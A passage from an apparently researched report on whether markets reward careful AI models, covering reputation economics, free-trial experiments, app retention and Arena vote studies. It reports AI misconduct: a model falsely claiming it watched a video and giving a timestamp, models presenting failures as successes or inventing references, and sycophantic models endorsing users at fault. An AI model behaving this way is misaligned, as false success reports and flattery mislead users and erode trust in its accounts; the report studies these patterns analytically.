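| After twelve months | $1.27 | $21.38 |

A patient developer needs only a small margin, even if buyers take a year to find out which model is careful. Selling the careful model is much harder when the delay is long and the market also changes fast. It would then have to cost more than $36 a month, and many buyers would probably settle for the careless one at $5.

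A new seller faces a further cost because buyers pay it only the price of the lowest quality until it has proved itself. In this example, a careful newcomer loses $10 a month on every user during that time, then recovers the loss from its later margin. An AI company with enough money can afford to wait, but the Bank of America Institute found that few households pay for AI. People on free plans can reward a careful developer only indirectly, for instance by subscribing later or recommending the model at work.

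Reputation also tends to close only part of the gap. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that sellers who set their quality once and for all choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed, because reputation rewards good quality only after a delay. The illustrative model shows the same pattern, with a ratio of 0.78 even when later revenue is three times first sales.

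In *Experts and quacks* (Sandford, 2010), customers' tolerance of bad outcomes can raise or lower a seller's incentive to become an expert. Tolerant customers make expertise less necessary, since a seller can fail and keep them, but they also stay longer, which makes them more valuable to keep. Some quacks always remain in the market.

### Good news and bad news

The kind of event from which buyers learn about quality also matters. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm whose quality depends on its past investment. The firm's reputation is the probability that buyers assign to its quality being high, and they pay more when that probability is higher.

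In some markets buyers learn from good news, such as a successful drug trial or an actor's Oscar. Suppose that only a high-quality firm can have such a breakthrough and that one breakthrough convinces everybody. If buyers thought there was a 10% chance that the firm was high-quality, a breakthrough raises that by 90 percentage points, but if they already thought the chance was 90%, it adds only 10. Firms therefore invest in quality when their reputation is poor and invest less once it is good.

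In other markets buyers learn from bad news, such as exploding batteries or a malpractice suit. Suppose only a low-quality firm can have a breakdown, and a single one destroys its reputation. A firm that buyers think is 90% likely to be high quality then has much more to lose than one they put at 10%. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found that firms with good reputations work to protect them in this case while those with poor ones give up, so the gap between them widens. They point to evidence from eBay, where sellers who have received negative feedback are more likely to receive more and to leave the site.

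People hear about the delayed traits of AI models mostly when something goes wrong. They talk about an invented reference, but hardly anyone reports that all six references in a leaflet were real. New abilities attract favourable attention, because one impressive demonstration can change many people's minds. If the theory carries over, a developer known for reliability has a strong reason to protect that reputation. A developer known for careless models would gain little from improving, since buyers would need a long time to notice that nothing was going wrong. A newcomer would do better to build something that impresses people at once.

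But careful models also fail sometimes, so a single failure does not prove that a model is bad. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found that when news about quality is imperfect like this and investment is cheap, there is an equilibrium in which firms with very good reputations stop investing, because buyers are sure enough of them to blame a failure on bad luck. These firms start investing again once their reputations have fallen far enough to be worth repairing. A leader in reliability could therefore let standards slip for a while without losing many customers.

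Sellers also influence which news buyers receive. *Promoting a Reputation for Quality* (Hauser, 2016) models a firm that can promote good news, for example by letting customers try the product, or censor bad news, such as failed safety tests. Promotion and quality support each other, because a firm gains from a good product only if people hear about it. Censorship is a substitute for quality, since either one reduces bad news. If censorship is cheaper, the firm may stop investing in quality. Buyers come to expect this, so the firm can end up worse off than if it could not hide bad news.

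When a model presents its failures as successes, its developer has less to gain from making it fail less often. In this way, the model has much the same effect as censorship, even if the developer never intended it.

### When competition creates trust

*Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, MIT, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about competition. In its model, the price is fixed, several identical sellers each choose a quality, and a buyer sees a noisy signal of each quality before deciding.

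If a buyer facing a single seller always bought, the seller would cut quality because it would make the sale anyway. To prevent this, she has to refuse whenever the signal of quality is poor, and because signals are noisy, she sometimes turns down a good product. Competition reduces this problem because a seller that cuts quality is less likely to produce the best signal, and so more likely to lose the sale to a rival. The buyer can then accept weaker signals, and more sales go through at the same quality, which Wolitzky calls the trust effect. With enough sellers or clear enough signals, quality also rises. But if signals are too noisy, nobody buys, however many sellers there are.

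Buyers in this model understand the sellers' incentives, unlike Spiegler's patients, who take one anecdote as proof. The assumption of a fixed price fits AI reasonably well, at least for free plans. The more important assumption is that quality is a single thing and that the signal measures it. If buyers judge AI models mainly by immediate traits, developers competing to produce the best signal will mainly compete on those traits. Adding more developers would then strengthen the incentive to make models quick and fluent, and could weaken the incentive to make them report failures honestly if the two goals compete for developers' effort.

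Better sellers can escape this problem if they can prove their delayed quality. Buyers should then become suspicious of sellers who publish nothing. *Competition over Cursed Consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) studies a market in which some buyers instead assume that such a seller is about average. With one good seller, one bad seller and only a few of these buyers, the bad seller can charge them more than its product is worth. The good seller would have to lower its price for everyone to win them over. Educating most of these buyers but not all can therefore leave the rest worse off. A second good seller solves the problem, because the two good sellers compete and drive the price down.

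Several AI developers make strong models, and public tests measure general ability, so this last condition may already hold for general ability. It is less likely to hold for delayed traits, where a developer may have no accepted way to prove its model is better.

### Which assumptions fit AI

The pessimistic and optimistic models differ mainly in the assumptions below.

| Assumption about | Pessimistic models | Optimistic models |
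|---|---|---|
| How buyers use evidence | They treat one story or one feature as the whole truth | They allow for luck and for what sellers stand to gain |
| What buyers see before choosing | Mostly immediate traits | A fair signal of overall quality |
| Revenue after the first sale | Small, or unrelated to delayed quality | Large, and dependent on delayed quality |
| News of poor quality | It stays with the buyer who suffered, or nobody notices | It soon reaches other buyers |
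| Work on immediate and delayed traits | Each makes the other more expensive | Each makes the other cheaper |

Spiegler's patients treat a single anecdote as proof, which is too pessimistic a description of most AI users. Users usually try a model on more than one task, and even twenty tasks are enough to expose a very unreliable one. The description fits better when users get no feedback, since they may then go on trusting an assistant that is always wrong, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. It therefore fits someone asking for legal or medical advice better than it fits a programmer whose code either runs or crashes.

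Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who made the product, which fits the leading AI developers well. These companies have valuable brand names and cannot easily disappear after a scandal. Klein and Leffler also assume that every failure becomes public, which is less realistic here. A court case invented by a model may reach the newspapers, but a weak argument in an internal report is usually seen only by the person who relied on it, and she may never recognise the weakness.

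Revenue after the first sale depends on the customer. A monthly subscription gives people a regular chance to leave, so quality that becomes apparent only over time is worth more to the developer, provided that people leave because of poor quality and not because a rival has launched a product. Retention data, discussed later, help to show how often poor quality is the reason. The optimistic models describe a buyer much like a company that signs a long contract only after checking the results it recorded during a pilot, and much less like a household on a free plan.

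The evidence so far suggests that the two kinds of quality reinforce each other when it comes to accuracy, which Arena voters valued most in the study by Fradkin and colleagues. A developer that wants to win quick comparisons therefore has good reason to make its models more accurate, at least on questions where voters can tell which answer is more accurate.

The pessimistic assumptions fit honest reporting of failure best, because a developer can lose a customer when its model reports a failure, while a false claim of success may never be discovered. Ordinary users on short trials therefore give developers little commercial reason to train for honesty. A developer could still do so because of its own standards or pressure from large customers, and what developers have actually done is a separate question.

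## What have free trials of software and other products shown?

Companies offered free trials of software and television long before they sold AI models. One company ran a very large randomised experiment on trial length. Most of the other evidence compares customers or apps that also differed in other ways.

### Seven, fourteen or thirty days

Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2021), in *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials*, analysed an experiment run by a large software company that sells a suite of programs by subscription and has a near-monopoly in its category. The company's standard trial lasted 30 days. For about five weeks from December 2015, it randomly assigned 337,724 new users to trials of 7, 14 or 30 days, and it followed them for two years. Users learned the length of their trial only after starting it, so the length could not affect who signed up.

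| | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | about 51,000 | about 51,000 | about 236,000 |
| Share who subscribed within two years | 15.4% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Months paid for, per person who started a trial | 2.35 | 2.27 | 2.20 |
| Revenue per person who started a trial (rescaled to hide the company's identity) | $83 | $81 | $77 |
| Average days of use during the trial | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
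| Average days between last use and the end of the trial | 4.6 | 9.8 | 21.1 |

The shortest trial, at 7 days, did best by a small margin. It produced about seven more subscribers per thousand people who started a trial than the 30-day version did (95% confidence interval roughly four to ten). The 14-day trial did not clearly produce more subscribers than the 30-day one. Revenue over the two years was about 8% higher with the 7-day trial than with the 30-day trial. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues treat this as profit because serving one more user costs the company almost nothing.

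People who subscribed after a 7-day trial kept paying for about as long as those who subscribed after a 30-day trial, an average of 16.2 months compared with 16.0. The 7-day group also subscribed 23 days sooner, which left them more of the two years in which to pay, so the small difference doesn't show that they were more loyal. Subscribers in the 7-day group signed up an average of 121 days after starting the trial, so some must have decided long after it ended.

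A seller can therefore earn more by offering a shorter trial, and in this case the buyers did not leave sooner. But the experiment varied only the length of the trial. Everyone tried the same software, and disappointed users had few rival products to turn to, so the results cannot show whether a longer trial would have helped buyers find a more reliable product.

### Why the shortest trial earned most

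The 30-day trial was more than four times as long as the 7-day one, but people used the software on only twice as many days. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues argue that a longer trial has two opposing effects. People use the product more, and heavier users are more likely to subscribe. But people also go longer without using it before the trial ends, and those who do are less likely to subscribe, perhaps because they have forgotten about it or decided they don't need it. The second effect was larger in this experiment.

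The evidence that longer trials caused both more use and more idle time is strong, because the company assigned the lengths at random. The evidence that more use led to more subscriptions is weaker, as the paper acknowledges, because people who needed the software most may have both used it more and been more likely to subscribe.

The same weakness affects the paper's case against free-riding, in which people finish a job during the trial and never pay. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues reject this explanation because heavy users were more likely to subscribe. An earlier version of the paper, *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (2020), described the people best served by a 7-day trial as likely free-riders. The difference matters for what buyers learn, because a free-rider has used the product and found it good enough for the job, while someone who forgets about it has hardly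 judged it.

The official length of a trial is a poor measure of how much evidence the user collects. Someone who works with an AI model on only three or four days of a month-long trial may complete no more than twenty tasks, too few to estimate its error rate well.

The most profitable length also depended on the user's experience. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues used a statistical model to choose a trial length for each user. It assigned 7 days to 69% of users, 14 days to 23% and 30 days to 8%. Beginners made up 82% of the 7-day group but only 34% of the 30-day group, so the most profitable policy would give the shortest trial to many of the people who knew the product least. The researchers estimated that, compared with giving everyone 30 days, these tailored lengths would raise subscriptions by 6.8%, only slightly more than the 5.6% gain from giving everyone 7 days.

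AI companies have a further reason to keep trials short, because they pay for the computing power that every answer uses. Phil Carter, an outside adviser who contributed comments to RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026), writes that many AI apps are shortening their trials and making their free versions less generous to cover these costs. RevenueCat sells software for managing app subscriptions.

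But the advantage of a 7-day trial may not carry over to AI assistants. The software in the experiment was complicated, and beginners tended to give up on it. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues suggest that simpler products may do better with longer trials, and a chatbot is simple to start using because the user only has to type a question.

### Customers won by a free trial

Offering a trial at all may also change which customers a company gets and how long they stay. Datta, Foubert and van Heerde (2015) studied this at a European provider of interactive digital television. For ten months, the company offered a three-month free trial alongside its regular contract, which committed customers to a year at about €16 a month. Trial customers could return the set-top box within the three months and pay nothing. If they kept it, they moved to a regular contract for the next nine months.

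The researchers followed 12,612 customers who joined through the trial and 3,900 who took the regular contract. By the end of the period covered by the data, 48% of the trial customers had left, compared with 34% of the regular customers. Some of that difference was inevitable because only trial customers could leave free of charge in the first three months. To compare the customers' longer-term value, the researchers excluded everyone who had left during those three months and simulated three years of payments and costs for the rest.

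A customer won by free trial was worth €101 on average, 59% less than the €245 for a regular customer. Before costs, the company received about €282 from a trial customer, 34% less than the €429 from a regular one. The gap was wider after costs because the company had spent about €170 to win each customer, which was a larger share of what it received from a trial customer. Datta and colleagues calculated that the trial would need to attract 2.42 times as many customers as the regular offer to be equally valuable.

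Because these customers chose their own contracts, the researchers paired each trial customer with a regular customer who had a similar background and had received similar marketing. A second method of correction gave much the same result. Neither method can fully rule out unmeasured differences, such as how much a person wanted digital television in the first place, and people who sign up for a year without trying the service presumably want it a lot.

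Another explanation from Datta and colleagues is that a free trial starts a weaker relationship with the customer. People who joined because the service was free may see that as their reason for having it, and may keep questioning whether it is worth paying for. Under either explanation, trial customers would leave sooner even if the trial had shown them accurately what the service was like.

Trial customers' decisions to stay also depended somewhat more on how much they used the service, and they responded more to advertising. A company that relies on free trials therefore gains a lot from getting people into the habit of using its product. An AI company could do that by making its model more reliable, but also by making it more pleasant to talk to or sending more reminders.

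The results of the television study and the software experiment are compatible because the software company compared trials of different lengths, while Datta and colleagues compared customers who had a trial with those who had none. A short trial can be better for a seller than a long one even if customers who commit without a trial are worth the most.

### Trials of a product that isn't ready

A trial can also lose a company customers. Foubert and Gijsbrechts (2016), in *Try it, you’ll like it—or will you?*, modelled trials of a new interactive digital television service that still had breakdowns. In their model, people learn about the service from their own use and from other people while its quality is still changing.

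Foubert later said the work began as a consulting project for a European telecoms company that wanted to know whether its three-month free trial was speeding up sales. A first, fairly simple analysis suggested that the company would have had more customers without the trial, and it stopped making the offer in that form. A more detailed model then suggested that this was because the trial brought in some people who liked the service but permanently put off others who tried it at its worst. In simulations, the company could avoid this by delaying the trial until it had thoroughly tested the service in the field.

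This is the hot stove effect in a commercial setting, since people who gave up on the service early never saw it improve. It is also evidence against the simplest version of the concern about short trials. The company lost potential customers when the service was unreliable during the trial, which gave it a reason to fix the service before inviting more people to try it. Those customers left because viewers notice when their television stops working. A developer whose model often crashes or refuses ordinary requests will lose trial users in the same way, but one whose model invents references may keep them, because an invented reference looks like a real one.

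The two television studies should not count as fully independent evidence, because they share an author and both concern three-month trials of interactive television in Europe.

Buyers who have no trial can make a different mistake. In *Feature Fatigue* (2005), Thompson, Hamilton and Rust found that people tended to choose products with many features before using them, but cared more about simplicity afterwards. People can judge ease of use quickly once they use a product, so for traits like this even a very short trial is much better than none. A buyer who compares AI assistants by their lists of features could make the same mistake, and an evening's use might be enough to correct it.

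### Why app data favour longer trials

RevenueCat's (2026) report covers more than 115,000 subscription apps, and its figures seem to contradict the software experiment. In the median app with a trial of 17 to 32 days, 42.5% of trials led to a paid subscription. The figure was 37.4% for trials of five to nine days and 25.5% for trials of four days or less. Yet 46.5% of apps now limit their trials to about four days or less, up from 42.1% a year earlier.

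RevenueCat thinks these developers are making a mistake, "sacrificing long-term conversion for a short-term dopamine dashboard spike". The trade publication Subscription Insider, in *RevenueCat Data Shows Subscription App Growth Concentrating at the Top*, attributes the trend to teams that want faster revenue and feedback. With a three-day trial, a developer learns within the week whether a new price or welcome screen works, and gets money sooner to spend on advertising. Developers may therefore prefer short trials even if they lose some customers.

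RevenueCat's figures don't show that a given app would gain from a longer trial, because developers chose the trial lengths and different kinds of app make different choices. Suppose that shortening the trial raises conversion by two percentage points in every app, from 42% to 44% in travel apps and from 22% to 24% in photo apps. If four fifths of the apps with long trials are travel apps and four fifths of those with short trials are photo apps, long trials convert 38% on average and short ones 28%. Long trials look ten points better even though every app would do better with a short one. The example is invented, but RevenueCat's median conversion rates for the two kinds of app differ by about as much, at 43.5% for travel apps and 22.2% for photo and video apps.

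App users often see a trial's length before starting it, so a three-day offer and a month-long offer may also attract different people. The software company prevented this by revealing the length only after the trial had begun.

Forgetting may matter even more. App store trials usually turn into paid subscriptions unless the user cancels, so someone who forgets about a month-long trial becomes a paying customer. In the software experiment, people had to subscribe to keep using the product, so anyone who forgot paid nothing. Idle time during a trial could raise conversion in the app data but lower it in the experiment. Some of the apparent success of long trials in the app data may come from people who forgot to cancel.

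The randomised experiment is better evidence about cause and effect, but it covers one company's software about ten years ago. An AI developer would have to run a similar experiment to find the best length for its own trial.

RevenueCat's data also show that 55.4% of people who cancelled a three-day trial did so on the first day, compared with 39.8% for seven-day trials and 31.1% for 30-day trials. RevenueCat concludes that an app wins or loses its subscribers in the first session. However, some users may cancel immediately to avoid a charge and then continue the trial, so these figures probably overstate how many people reject an app on the first day.

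Customers who pay early do not seem to leave sooner. Apps that put a paywall in front of new users turn a median of 10.7% of downloads into paying customers within 35 days, compared with 2.1% for apps with a free version. After a year, the two groups have kept nearly the same share of their subscribers. This fits the software experiment, although here too the developers chose their own approach.

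RevenueCat has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools to the developers it advises, though this gives it no obvious reason to favour long trials. Its sample includes only apps that use its platform and have reached a minimum number of installs or level of revenue, so it leaves out many that failed early and does not represent all apps.

### Why AI apps lose more subscribers

RevenueCat counts an app as an AI app if AI provides its main value, as in chatbots, writing tools and photo editors. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that these apps keep 21.1% of their annual subscribers after a year, compared with 30.7% for other apps. For monthly subscriptions, the figures are 6.1% and 9.5%. The share of subscribers who stay is about 30% lower for AI apps, which RevenueCat inaccurately describes as losing customers 30% faster. Both kinds of app lose most of their annual subscribers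 within a year, 78.9% for AI apps and 69.3% for others.

Downloads of AI apps are more likely to lead to a trial than downloads of other apps, at 8.5% compared with 5.6%, according to PPC Land. Some press reports present these figures as the share of trials that lead to payment, but they are far too low for that, because RevenueCat's medians for that share range from about 22% to 44% across app categories. The figures therefore don't show that people who try AI apps are more likely to pay afterwards.

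Strong early interest followed by heavy losses is what one would expect if AI apps made a good first impression and then disappointed people. Hidden errors could be part of the reason, but several other explanations fit the same figures:

- **Curiosity.** RevenueCat's chief executive, Jacob Eiting, suggests that AI apps which don't solve their retention problem are "riding a wave of consumer curiosity". Other people may want an app for a single job, such as a set of portraits, and leave satisfied.
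- **Price.** AI apps earn 41% more per paying customer. If that reflects higher prices, customers have more reason to ask whether the subscription is still worth it.
- **Rivals.** Developers launched more than 14,700 new subscription apps in January 2026, about seven times as many as four years earlier. A general assistant may also add the one feature that a small app sells.
- **Failed payments.** On Google Play, 31% of all subscription cancellations come from billing problems, compared with 14% on Apple's App Store. A difference in where AI apps sell could therefore change their losses without any customer making a decision.

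Data on different kinds of AI app could help separate these explanations. People can judge an edited photo by looking at it, but may take months to discover that an app gave them bad advice. If hidden errors drive people away, the gap between AI apps and other apps should be wider for advice than for photo editing, after allowing for price and app age. The pattern may differ at the large AI providers, which many people use for everyday work.

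If most customers leave because they were only curious or because a rival has released something new, greater reliability would keep few of them, and low retention gives developers less reason to invest in reliability. If 21.1% of an AI app's annual subscribers renewed every year, later payments would be worth about 27% of the first one, compared with 44% at the 30.7% rate of other apps. Both figures are probably too low, because renewal rates usually rise among people who have already stayed a year. Even so, an AI app that loses customers this quickly has to earn most of its money from the first payment, which people decide on during the trial or soon after it.

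## What do people reward when they judge a single answer?

Subscription figures show who paid, but not which behaviours persuaded them. Votes on single answers are more informative because researchers can measure how the winning answer differed from the losing one. Judging a single answer is also a very short trial, so if first impressions mislead people, the effect should appear in these votes.

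### From votes to rankings

Arena picks the two models in each comparison at random, so a model's record doesn't depend on who chose to try it. To turn votes into a ranking, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired contests. Each model gets a rating r, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_A − r_B)/400))

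A lead of 100 points gives A a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%.

Such a rating mixes what a model's answers contain with how they look. Arena's style adjustment is meant to separate the two. It adds to the formula the differences in length, headings, list items and bold text between the two answers, and uses all the votes together to estimate how much each difference helps an answer win beyond what the two models' ratings predict. The adjusted ranking has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

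Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its answers are usually twice as long. If an answer twice as long wins 55% of votes against an otherwise equal one, length explains about half of A's advantage, and adjusting for length cuts A's expected share from 60% to about 55%. This is fair if the extra text was padding, but if it made the answers more complete, the adjustment removes a real advantage.

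### Accuracy as protection against bad answers

In the most detailed study of these votes, Fradkin and colleagues combined their AI judge's accuracy scores with thirteen style features of each answer, including length, tables, emoji, tone and hedging. They told the judge to ignore style and helpfulness, and analysed 128,317 English-language votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025.

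Their choice model gives each answer a value V, made up of its style and the general appeal of the model that wrote it, minus a cost for inaccuracy. If a voter picks one of the two answers, the chance that it is A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

The researchers estimated the effect of each step down the accuracy scale from the data, requiring only that lower accuracy never makes an answer more appealing to the average voter. The table shows their estimates as votes between two answers from the same model that are alike in style.

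| Accuracy score of the rival answer | Share of all answers with this score | How often a perfect answer beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16% | 53% |
| 8 | 9% | 56% |
| 7 | 4% | 57% |
| 6 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 62% |
| 4 | 9% | 68% |
| 3 | 3% | 79% |
| 2 | 7% | 87% |
| 1 | 4% | 95% |
| 0 | 1% | 99% |

Accuracy affects votes more than any other attribute, mostly because voters avoid bad answers. They nearly always reject an answer that is wrong from start to finish, but they only slightly prefer a perfect answer to one with a minor error or an unsupported claim, which would score a 6 or 7 under the judge's instructions.

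By comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, that is roughly three times as long. That much extra length can make up for a small error but not a large one. A longer answer that scored 7 would narrowly beat a perfect shorter one, with about 52% of votes, while one that scored 3 would lose 71% of the time.

Voters also differ in how much they care about accuracy. In the main version of the choice model, 16% of voters give it no weight. A version that allows negative weights fits about equally well, and in it 10% of voters mildly prefer less accurate answers. A third version fits somewhat better and sorts voters into three groups: 35% give accuracy a weight close to zero, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average. If that version is right, the last group provides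 about 90% of the reward for accuracy.

These percentages may reflect differences between occasions more than differences between people. The analysis treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so a voter who checks one answer carefully and skims the next is counted as two people with different tastes. The type of request also matters. For requests that usually call for long, heavily formatted answers, a perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 54% of the time.

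The judge's mistakes probably make accuracy look less important than it is. When a second AI model rescored a sample, it agreed with the first on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high in 81% of cases. But it agreed on only 46% of the answers the first had rated middling. If some answers scored 7 are really perfect, voters have no reason to prefer a 10 over them.

### Errors that votes cannot register

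Voters may barely distinguish a perfect answer from a slightly flawed one because they don't mind small errors or because they don't notice them. The votes look the same in both cases. Voters who don't mind the errors are getting what they want, but voters who don't notice them in a short trial are missing something they would care about.

An error that both the voter and the judge miss is even harder to detect. The flawed answer gets a perfect score, so its win counts as evidence that voters reward accuracy. The judge scores the answer from its text and the prompt, and it may accept a well-formed reference to an article that doesn't exist, as the physiotherapist did. Fradkin and colleagues point out that the choice model also credits an answer for containing a link, whether or not the link works.

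One answer in their data falsely reported success. A user gave a model a link to a YouTube video and asked when the player wearing number 4 came up to bat. The model replied that it had watched the video and that the moment was at 15:48. The judge scored this 0 because the model couldn't watch videos. A voter who didn't know that would have had to open the video to check the answer, and an honest reply that the model couldn't watch it would have looked less helpful.

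People also vote before an answer has had any consequences, so their votes cannot reflect whether a program still worked a month later or whether advice turned out well. Arena's data link few votes by the same person, and mostly within one sitting, so they contain almost no information about whether anyone changed their mind.

### Length and formatting in other arenas

Votes collected elsewhere also favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, though the size of the effect depends on what researchers hold constant. *What Wins a Vote?* analysed French votes on compar:IA and found that answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning, before controlling for other features. Controlling for other formatting reduced this to 19%, and adding controls for length and language reduced it to 11%. Odds 11% higher mean winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%.

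Length itself added 8% to the odds of winning. A more varied vocabulary added 17%, more than any formatting feature. Voters can notice vocabulary only by reading, so the French voters were doing more than glancing at the layout. Bold text was also much less strongly linked to winning in conversations with several turns. However, people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those voters or their questions may have been different from the start.

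Small advantages can still change a ranking when many models are close together. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone dropped Mistral Large 2512 from third to 24th. The researchers compared the original and adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better, and they recommend publishing both.

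In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a chat assistant from the same starting model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared their answers. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

The poor quality of some short answers explains this preference better than haste does. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic. One assistant gave answers of fewer than 150 characters about a fifth of the time, and it came last. The 72% therefore includes a reasonable preference for complete answers and is not comparable with the 60% from Arena, which holds accuracy fixed.

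In the same experiment, votes and benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.73 across the ten assistants, so people mostly preferred the more capable ones. But the assistant with the best score in a mathematics competition came eighth in the votes. Its hidden reasoning was long, and it sometimes used up its token allowance before writing an answer. When the agents then trained their assistants further on the votes, the typical answer of the assistant that rose most became about eight times as long. A later section examines this kind of adaptation.

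### Citations nobody opened

References are meant to help readers check an answer, so votes on answers that cite sources are a useful test of whether people judge more than appearance. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on AI models that search the web before answering. Answers that cited more sources won more often, after the researchers accounted for which model wrote each one.

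For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it, and counted the citations of each kind. Supporting citations helped an answer win (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant ones helped almost as much (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect on whether an answer won.

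The simplest explanation is that most voters saw the citations and did not open them. These findings are stronger evidence than the Arena estimates are that people who judge quickly miss something they would want to know, since it's hard to think of a reason to value an irrelevant source as much as a relevant one. But the findings are correlations, and answers with more irrelevant citations may also have covered more material, which voters may have liked.

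People do not always prefer answers with more citations. Models that reason before answering cited fewer sources than comparable models without this ability, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages, yet three of them had the highest win rates. In ordinary Arena votes, where only 4% of answers contained a link, Fradkin and colleagues found that links slightly reduced an answer's appeal on average, though the effect varied greatly between voters. People may favour references only on questions where they expect a search.

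### What capability buys, and where

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, is a separate analysis of Arena votes. It found that an extra ten points on a 100-point index of benchmark scores raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%. In the study by Fradkin and colleagues, the same ten points raise it to only about 53%. That study accounted for the accuracy of each answer separately, which partly explains the gap. Capable models win partly because their answers are more accurate and better laid out.

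Caoui also estimated how much users gained from new models between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater capability accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and improvements in tone, readability, length and formatting accounted for the rest. Capability's share was 71% for coding but only 53% to 56% for practical guidance, such as how-to questions and advice.

Style therefore counts for more on questions where users find it hardest to check the substance, which fits the idea that people fall back on what they can see. But tone and clarity also matter more in advice than in code, so some of the difference is probably a sensible preference.

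Matching answers to personal taste can also favour models with lower benchmark scores. In a simulation, Fradkin and colleagues chose among ten models' answers according to each voter's estimated tastes. The chosen answers beat those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the group, 65% of the time. Yet they came from models that averaged 63 on the benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini. A service that learned its users' tastes from votes could please them more while using less capable models.

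### Speed, eagerness and doubt

There is little evidence that people reward speed when they judge a single answer. Caoui found that among models with equal benchmark scores, voters gave less favour to those that reason before answering, and attributed this to their slowness. But the Arena data do not record how long an answer took. Fradkin and colleagues, who used the same Arena releases and also measured accuracy, found no clear difference between reasoning models and others. The French experiment described earlier, which varied the waiting time, found no preference for instant answers. Speed may still affect which assistant people return to, but votes on single answers do not establish that.

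There is even less evidence on eagerness. None of these studies measured whether a model volunteered extra help or took on a task it should have questioned. The closest measure is positive tone, which includes praise such as calling a question insightful. In both Arena studies, a positive tone helped very little, winning about 51% of votes against a neutral one. Caoui estimates that voters disliked a negative tone, which won about 42% of votes, but Fradkin and colleagues found no such effect.

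People are slightly less likely to vote for an answer that expresses doubt. Answers that Caoui classes as tentative, which include those with phrases such as "this might help" or "I don't know", won about 45% of votes against neutral ones. In the study by Fradkin and colleagues, which compares answers of equal accuracy, tentative answers won between 47% and 48%. Assertive language also reduced an answer's share of the vote on average, but by less, so voters were not simply rewarding confidence.

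Fradkin and colleagues estimate that more than a third of voters would prefer the tentative version. The studies do not separate justified doubt from needless hedging. They group an answer that reports finding no evidence with one that qualifies every sentence unnecessarily, though a reader could reasonably welcome the first and dislike the second. The penalty for justified doubt could therefore be larger or smaller than these averages, or there may be none.

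### Agreeable advice in one sitting

Arena votes mostly concern questions with some factual content. When people ask for advice about their own behaviour, an answer can please them by taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often models do this. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

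The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a single reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and half got one that disapproved.

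Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the approving AI more and rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Some called it objective or fair even though it had only repeated their own view.

The approval also changed how people saw the conflict. In the live conversations, those who talked to the approving chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

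In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, but this made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict. In the other, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but it swayed both groups equally. A model could therefore remain as influential after a developer removed its flattering tone, as long as it still took the user's side.

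These experiments come close to directly testing whether a short trial rewards harmful behaviour, but they have two important limits. There was no neutral condition, so the people who preferred approval were in effect comparing it with disapproval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism, and users might have liked that best. The researchers also measured people's intentions at the end of one sitting, but did not observe whether they came back to the chatbot or what happened to their relationships.

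The results fit Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that commercial models already flatter about as much as people like. The approving chatbot in the live conversations behaved much like those models, and people preferred it to one that sided against them. If so, users' ratings would discourage developers from making their models more flattering, but also from making them as critical as a frank friend.

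Agreement can also benefit a company even if users don't enjoy it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model in which people check surprising answers more carefully than answers that confirm what they already thought. In this model, a company gains by shifting its AI's answers towards the user's beliefs because users check those answers less carefully. The physiotherapist, for example, was more likely to look up a reference that contradicted her leaflet than one that supported it. Users are therefore less likely to discover an error during a trial if it fits what they already believe.

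### How much weight the votes can bear

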